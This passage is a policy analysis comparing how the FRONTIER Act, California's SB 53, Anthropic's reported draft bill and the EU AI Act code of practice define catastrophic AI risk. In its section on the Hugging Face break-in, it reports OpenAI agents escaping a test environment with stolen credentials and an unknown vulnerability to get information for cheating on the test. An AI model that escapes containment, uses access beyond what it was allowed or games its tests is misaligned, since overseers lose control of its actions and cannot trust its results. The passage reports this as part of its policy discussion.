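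Critics mainly objected that the clause might preempt many other laws, since it covered any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock would have accepted "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects, but he thought a court would probably read this clause more broadly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the draft's distinction between developing a model and deploying it is unworkable, because developers do the core safety work while building the model. For example, a state law requiring companies to train their chatbots not to encourage self-harm might count as regulating development, although its purpose is to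 protect users.

The draft does not appear to have become a bill. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and its sponsors introduced the frontier provisions separately the following month.

### New wording for weapons

Obernolte, Trahan and two more members of each party introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores the single-incident rule. It also has California's thresholds, entries for unsupervised crimes and evasion of control, and three exclusions, with only small changes of wording, but its weapons entry is substantially different from California's.

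California's entry covers "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, while the federal entry covers "assistance that is not publicly available" in the development or release of a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon".

By adding cyber weapons, the federal bill closes a gap in the state laws, which do not seem to cover a cyberattack that a human hacker directs throughout. Under the bill, such an attack could count if the model helped the hacker write the malicious software. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon", so a developer could still argue that an ordinary hacking tool is not one.

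Requiring non-public help instead of expert-level help broadens the weapons entry, because a model that supplies one simple but unpublished fact could now qualify. It also narrows the entry, because help that anybody can get from a rival's chatbot is arguably "publicly available". California prevents that argument by excluding only information that is available from a source other than a foundation model. The federal bill repeats this exclusion, but its weapons entry has no such limit. Once one freely downloadable model could help with a nerve agent, a developer might argue that similar help from its own model no longer counted.

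A developer could argue that its own chatbot's advice is publicly available, because anyone can open an account. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the entry as covering help "not otherwise publicly available", but the bill omits the word "otherwise", which would defeat that argument. A court would probably read the word into the bill, because without it the entry would leave out the most widely used models.

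### Borrowing from Illinois

Between June and July, the sponsors moved from California's rules towards those of Illinois. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does. The FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours, in wording that matches the New York and Illinois laws.

The bill also requires annual audits of large frontier developers. Its rules on auditors' expertise and on what they must report repeat much of the wording of Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker had signed less than three weeks earlier. The drafters seem to have taken these rules from Illinois.

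The bill defines a large developer differently from all three states. It requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A laboratory well funded by investors could therefore have federal duties even if its revenue was far below the states' $500 million threshold.

It also treats any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have had to report an escape like the one in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

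### Audits, lawsuits and state laws

The FRONTIER Act uses the definition in several ways that state laws do not. One is to judge the safeguards of "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. These developers must hire a licensed independent verification organization, a private body that assesses whether their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

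This test compares all of a model's benefits, however small, with only the risks of disasters large enough to meet the threshold. A verifier would count a model's expected value to drug research as a benefit and the chance that it helps someone start an epidemic as a risk. The chance of a chemical attack that kills 30 people would not count, because 30 deaths are below the threshold.

The verifiers also get a liability shield much like the one in Illinois's failed SB 3444, but the bill does not protect the developer, as SB 3444 would have. A licensed verifier is immune from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk comes about. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier carelessly approves a model that is then used in an attack that kills 60 people, their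 families cannot sue the verifier for negligence, but the shield would not apply if the attack killed 40 people, injured nobody else and did little property damage.

The definition also helps determine which state laws Congress would displace. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. This is close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock wanted, but the bill's version has no expiry date.

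The word "new" could be a problem for the sponsors, because California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are existing obligations that were in force before the federal act. The summary weighs against that argument, as does the ban on both adopting and enforcing state laws.

A higher casualty threshold would leave states more room to legislate on disclosure and audits. If Congress raised the figure from 50 to 500, a state could arguably require safety plans for attacks that hurt 200 people, since those would no longer meet the federal definition of catastrophic risk. Even with the present figure, a state might be able to require plans for attacks that hurt 50 people or fewer. Developers would reply that one plan covers attacks of every size, so such a requirement would also regulate their catastrophic-risk policies.

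California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because protecting employees from retaliation is not one of the three areas. SB 53's whistleblower chapter contains the law's second definition of catastrophic risk, which might therefore outlast the main one. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower provisions, although the June draft had some.

### Why stopping a model is different

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and could last 45 days. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, but courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.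 Penalties for violations could reach $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

A broad definition puts little burden on developers in a disclosure law, because a company that is unsure whether its model could contribute to a nerve agent attack can add a few pages to its safety plan. If the same uncertainty justified an emergency order, the company could lose its main product for months. California's definition requires only a "foreseeable and material risk", which a model with strong skills in biology might well pose from the day of its release. A power to stop models therefore needs a further condition, and the federal drafters chose to require imminence.

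The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the word "imminent" may add very little. A risk can be present today even if any attack is years away. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody is known to be trying. Commerce could say that the risk is present. The developer would answer that "imminent" must mean an attack is close, because otherwise the word would have no effect.

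The developer's reading fits the ordinary meaning better, but it would make the power much less useful against biological weapons. A group might need the model's advice while learning to grow a pathogen, months before an attack. By the time the attack is close, the group may have all the instructions it needs, and suspending the model would achieve little. An imminence requirement is better suited to a model that is already attacking a power grid by itself.

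The casualty threshold is also harder to apply in an emergency order than in a safety plan. A company writing a plan can treat 50 casualties as a rough indication of scale, but at a hearing on an order, the Secretary would need adequate evidence about an attack that had not happened yet. If experts expected a gas attack to hurt between 20 and 80 people, Commerce could argue that there was a material risk of more than 50 casualties, and the developer could argue that a number that high was too unlikely to count.

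A gap in the list of causes also has more serious consequences when the list limits emergency powers. Under SB 53, a developer can still choose to prepare for truck bombings. But Commerce could not use an emergency order to suspend a model that was helping terrorists plan a truck bombing for the next day, however many people were in danger, unless another listed cause applied.

The FRONTIER Act makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It does not stop officials from using another law on different grounds, so the government would keep whatever other powers it has to deal with dangers outside the definition.

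The government has already forced a company to withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Bullock writes that, in practice, this required the company to revoke all public access. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would have needed to issue an emergency order to take such a step out of fear of an imminent catastrophe. It might still have used export controls if its stated reason had been to keep a hacking tool from foreign users.

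### Anthropic's draft

Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a bill of its own. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of a disaster that would leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or do damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from the creation or release of a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

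If that list is complete, Anthropic's draft leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. CNA, The News International and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* all mention only biological ones, but all three rely on Politico and none quotes the clause, so their agreement doesn't confirm the omission. A journalist could have shortened "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" to its most familiar example. But "creation or release" is California's own phrase, which suggests that somebody was following the text closely, so the omission is still plausible.

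The definition can determine whether a model may be suspended. If a model were helping a group prepare a gas attack that would injure 70 people at a railway station, Commerce could suspend it under the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft as reported, a judge would have no ground to suspend it, because the gas is not a biological weapon and the model has not escaped anyone's control.

The two proposals also differ on who decides whether to suspend a model. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order the suspension, so the model would stay available until the judge ruled. This would protect a company from a hasty or politically motivated order, which Anthropic has reason to worry about after losing public access to Fable 5. It would also delay the response to a real emergency, though a judge can act within hours.

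CNA reports that Anthropic's draft prohibits any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. If the ban is that broad, a gap in the list could leave nobody in the federal government with the power to act. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act covers only actions based on imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's draft may have a comparable limit that press accounts left out.

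An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the company's draft bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Charlie Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would override state rules in the same three areas. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so it presumably considers its own draft strong enough to justify overriding those rules.

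| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, as reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Apparently more than 50 people or more than $1 billion; no single-incident rule | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion |
| Weapons | CBRN weapons | Non-public assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | Creation or release of a biological weapon; no others reported |
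| Other causes | Cybersecurity risks and loss of control, according to the sponsors | Unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evasion of control | Cyberattack; evasion of control |
| Legal function | Safety plans, reports and independent audits | The same, plus emergency orders, immunity for verifiers and the scope of preemption | Condition for a court order that suspends a model |
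| Effect on state law | Blocks laws specifically regulating model development for three years | Blocks new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, related audits and incident reporting, with no expiry date | Blocks rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
| Status, December 2026 | Discussion draft; sponsors introduced its frontier provisions as H.R. 9925 | Introduced July 23; no sign of a floor vote; lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 | In private circulation in October; no sponsor reported |

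### Other congressional texts

Several other proposals refer to the same weapons without California's thresholds. An amendment by Representative Bob Latta, dated June 18, 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026), defines a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The term includes the potential for AI to "substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon. It also includes disruption of critical infrastructure that is reasonably likely to have a significant effect on security, the economy or public health. The weapons provision sets no minimum number of casualties, so a model could qualify by helping with a weapon that would hurt only a few people.

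The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill, used these dangers to decide which models to regulate. It covered certain models designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department would have recommended changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, based on model capabilities that could create these risks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, but its regular review is an alternative to a definition that stays the same until legislators amend it.

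The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers above a computing threshold take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government could keep an untested model off the market without proving that a catastrophe was imminent. The News International also mentions a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz on catastrophic AI risks, but does not describe its definition.

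None of these had become law by mid-October 2026, when CNA reported that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law.

### Is SB 53 strong enough for the whole country?

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in 2025 that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard, partly because it gives officials no authority to respond when a catastrophe is imminent. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders largely address this objection, though they might come too late for a biological attack.

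The group also feared a standard that cannot keep up with the technology, and that concern still applies to the definition of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for safety plans and review them every year. But this official could not change the casualty threshold or add to the list of causes.

The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it, even though the official must consider advances in computing efficiency. This could become a serious weakness if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The June draft would at least have made Congress reconsider preemption after three years.

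Bullock responds to complaints about SB 53 by arguing that a federal agency could do more with similar duties than a state can. He approves of the law's light touch but says companies can comply with it without disclosing much. His example is Elon Musk's xAI, whose published safety framework describes its practices in cursory and general terms. He argues that California has no realistic way to demand more, whereas the Commerce Department could set minimum standards by regulation.

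Bullock makes a similar argument about audits in Illinois. Developers there will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding, and SB 315 gives the state no explicit power to write rules against this. Federal licensing could remove lenient auditors from the market. This is also a reply to commentators who think a federal law would add little to what three states already require. He adds that the federal government will probably need to regulate AI eventually for national security reasons and should start building the expertise now.

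His case depends on the Commerce Department being willing to do the work, and he admits that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical about AI safety concerns. The FRONTIER Act reduces its reliance on Commerce by letting state attorneys general enforce many of its duties, including the duty to follow a published safety plan. But only Commerce could issue an emergency order or write the minimum standards. If Commerce wrote weak standards, developers could keep publishing plans as vague as xAI's, and the states could not require better plans for catastrophic risks.

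## Has the definition spread outside the United States?

The European Union names CBRN weapons as a danger of advanced AI models, but it did not copy the American definition. Its AI Act dates from June 2024, fifteen months before California enacted SB 53, and the Act's definitions set no number of casualties or amount of damage. A government can list CBRN weapons as an AI risk without having read SB 53, because international texts had grouped these dangers together since 2023. Copying would show in details such as the figure of 50 people, the single-incident rule or the phrase "expert-level assistance".

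### How Europe defines systemic risk

The EU's counterpart to catastrophic risk is "systemic risk", and companies whose general-purpose models pose it have extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, sets three tests. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build products on the models.

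Harm to public safety can be enough to show the market impact the definition requires. The definition doesn't rule out a gas attack that injures only 30 people, which would be too small for SB 53. But it also sets no number that a company can check its model against, so the company has more to argue about with regulators.

The first test also changes over time. If small, free models could one day guide someone through making a nerve agent, a company could argue that the danger was no longer specific to the most advanced models. It could not easily make that argument in California, where the exclusion for public information does not count other foundation models as a source.

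The European rules also cover more models. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU's AI Office can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more between the European and California thresholds.

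### CBRN weapons in the Act and the code

The EU AI Act refers to weapons in *Recital 110*, not in its definition of systemic risk. Recitals are introductory passages that explain the Act's purposes but create no duties of their own. According to Recital 110, "international approaches" had identified CBRN risks as needing attention, including the ways models could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons. The same sentence also mentions cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

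The more detailed treatment is in a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance with the Act in other ways. European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with the most advanced models, requires signatories to assess four risks in every case:

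- CBRN attacks or accidents, including help that makes an attack much easier or much more harmful;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Three of these have close equivalents in SB 53, but the European entries are broader. If a hobbyist with no wish to hurt anyone followed a model's instructions for growing a dangerous microbe, and it escaped and killed 60 people, California's weapons entry probably would not apply, because the hobbyist was not making a weapon. The code's entry would, because it includes accidents and covers "weapons or materials". It also covers the "use" of a weapon, so it would clearly apply if terrorists stole a finished nuclear bomb and asked a model how to detonate it. The code's cyberattack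 entry includes help to human hackers, whereas California's requires the model to act without meaningful oversight.

The list is also open-ended. Signatories must look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. A company can drop any of these from its assessment if it does not meet the tests for systemic risk, so a biased hiring tool does not automatically require a catastrophe plan. It is less clear whether the code covers conventional explosives. Its list of dangerous capabilities adds "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" to the CBRN ones, but a company could argue that "such" limits this to weapons of similar destructive power.

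Signatories also have to do more with their risk assessments than SB 53 requires. Before putting a model on the market, they must decide whether its systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. Companies have considerable freedom because they write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but leaving a danger off the European list could still affect whether a model is released, whereas in California it only shortens the required safety plan.

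### One death can be a serious incident

The Act uses a separate term, "serious incident", for harm that has already happened. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, so a single death qualifies, for example if a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient dies.

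The code gives signatories different deadlines for different kinds of harm, counted from the day they learn that their model was involved.

| Harm | First report under the EU code | Treatment under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No separate entry |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate entry, though theft of a model's weights counts if someone dies or suffers bodily injury |
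| Death of one person | 10 days | Counts if it results from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or from loss of control |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Bodily injury counts on the same conditions as a death; property damage must exceed $1 billion and meet the other parts of the definition; no entry for rights or the environment |

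CSIS exaggerates the difference by comparing the European list with the American thresholds for catastrophic risk. Those thresholds mainly determine what a developer must plan for, while the European list defines serious incidents, which companies must report after they happen. The closer Californian equivalent is the critical safety incident, which can also be a single death if a stolen or uncontrolled model causes it. The European term is still much broader because it covers harms such as a wrong dose of medicine, which involves neither theft nor loss of control.

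CSIS also includes serious cybersecurity breaches in the Act's definition of a serious incident, but those come from the code and are not listed in Article 3. CSIS adds that companies have longer to report in Europe than under most US bills, but this depends on the incident and the state. For a single death, Europe's 10-day deadline is longer than New York's 72 hours but shorter than California's ordinary 15 days. For a disrupted power grid, the EU's two-day deadline is shorter than the ordinary deadline in all three states.

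### The Hugging Face break-in under both texts

A July 2026 incident shows how far apart the two sets of rules are. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to try to get secret information that would help it cheat on the test. OpenAI had reduced the model's guardrails because the test was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

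The code's reporting rule fits this case well because it covers a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks, and applies even if nobody is hurt. A signatory in OpenAI's position would have five days to send the AI Office an initial report describing the harm, the chain of events and its response. It would have to update that report at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident and then, within 60 days, send a final report analyzing the causes.

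The Act's own definition covers break-ins less clearly. A break-in that kills nobody and damages little property might not be a serious incident under Article 3, unless it disrupted critical infrastructure or breached rules that protect people's personal data. The Act also excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market, whereas the code commits signatories to track incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". A company that had not signed the code could therefore more easily argue that it did not have to report a break-in by an unreleased model.

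In California, the episode could plausibly count as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that tries to cheat on a test is arguably deceiving the company that set it, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not help a company whose test had another purpose. But stealing credentials and exploiting a software flaw are not obviously deceptions of the developer, and the state would also have to show the increase in catastrophic risk. Pho's report that SB 53 did not cover the episode is therefore probably right, though the deception clause leaves some doubt.

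On September 4, the sponsors of the three state laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of the New York State Assembly and Daniel Didech, jointly called on AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify, according to KTVU. They called the break-in a "warning shot" and said the pact should not replace state, federal or international action. If California also adopts the amendment OpenAI has proposed, which would apply regardless of casualties or damage, its law will move closer to the European code on this point. That would be weak evidence of European influence, because the break-in is reason enough for the change.

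### The common sources, by date

The earliest common source is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which CSIS calls the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. It grouped CBRN weapons with cyberattacks and evasion of human control, the three dangers that now appear in SB 53 and the European code. CSIS adds that the order's computing threshold became a benchmark for EU negotiators, who were working on their own rules for advanced models at about the same time and settled on a lower threshold.

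Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at about the time of the order. The governments there issued the Bletchley Declaration, which CSIS describes as a commitment to risk-based policies. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories and thinks the text probably reflects negotiations with them in the weeks before the Seoul summit. It finds that the commitments and the later laws share four basic duties: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them.

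The AI Act followed in June 2024. Its recital on CBRN risks refers to unnamed "international approaches", and some of the recital's wording resembles the order's. It describes lowering barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use". Vermont's H.341, which closely follows the order's definition of a dual-use model, similarly describes making it easier for nonexperts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The European drafters may have taken this wording from the order or from another international text of the period, but not from SB 53, which did not yet exist.

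Companies' own safety policies are another source. In the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The law then made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The companies' policies explain the origin of this duty better than the origin of the definition, because the legislature did not attribute the figure of 50 people or the list of causes to the companies in those findings.

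It is harder to tell whether the companies influenced the European code or the code influenced them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the code's rules on identifying risks with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies date from April and May 2025, before the final code, and Google DeepMind's dates from September. But OpenAI's was its second version and Google DeepMind's its third, so these dates do not show who had an idea first.

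### Did one side export its model?

CSIS bases its claim that the frameworks developed together mainly on the people and companies that took part on both sides of the Atlantic. Their involvement makes mutual influence likely but doesn't show which words or ideas each side took from the other.

The dates support CSIS on the duties. The EU published its final code by July 12, 2025, when AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) described it as just finished. California added safety plans to SB 53 the same month. Neither side had time to study the other's finished text, but American legislators and their advisers could have borrowed from the code's earlier drafts. The EU process had spent nine months taking comments on those.

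CSIS also cites University of Oxford research that found much in common between the code and companies' published policies, but CSET thinks the code goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, since a company may already test whether its models can help with biological weapons, but less thoroughly than the code requires. CSET's judgment suggests that the European drafters did more than write down what companies were already doing.

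The definitions are the best evidence that neither side exported its model. American bills based on Europe's model would probably mention manipulation or fundamental rights, but CSIS finds neither among the risks in the state bills it compared. If Europe had imported the American model, its texts would probably have a casualty threshold. CSIS concludes that the frameworks agree on how to govern a model but disagree on what to govern. Years of contact among the same experts and companies produced similar safety plans on both sides, but no common definition of the disaster those plans should prevent.

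American legislation shows small signs of European influence. Illinois's failed liability bill, SB 3444, would have accepted a commitment to the EU's safety rules, and its exemption for models similar to earlier ones resembles one in the European code. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety plans, so a company could include parts of the code in its published plan without any change to California's definition of catastrophe.

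The people who led the drafting of the European Commission's code hoped its influence would spread, and in a statement published with it they called it a possible "starting point for global standards". American experts have made a similar claim for California. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and twelve co-authors write that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will have consequences around the world. Another government could adopt those choices without the statute's wording, for example by using California's incident-reporting form but writing its own definition of what to report.

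### How to recognise a copy in other countries

CSIS's comparison includes no national bill from the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Brazil, Australia or India, so it does not show whether any of those countries has copied the definition.

A reference to CBRN weapons in a foreign bill would not be enough to show that it copied the American definition, because the drafter could have taken the term from the summit texts, the AI Act or a company's safety policy. A computing threshold of 10^26 would also be weak evidence. A threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident would be much stronger evidence, especially if the bill also mentioned help with the "creation or release" of a weapon. A foreign drafter might convert $1 billion into local currency, but would have little reason to invent an exclusion for information available "from a source other than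 a foundation model". The phrase "theft by false pretense" would also suggest copying in a country whose criminal law does not use it, as it does in Illinois, where the criminal law does not use it either.

The date of a bill would also matter. CSIS observes that international summits have moved away from safety since 2024. The February 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and India's 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. A legislator drafting a frontier AI bill now will find less material on catastrophic risk in recent summit texts and may be more likely to start from an enacted law, as legislators in Illinois did.

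CSIS also notes that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent" from the process that shaped the existing frameworks. If a Brazilian or Indian bill closely matched California's definition, it would therefore be more likely than the Michigan and Illinois bills to have been copied directly rather than drafted in parallel by the same circle of advisers.
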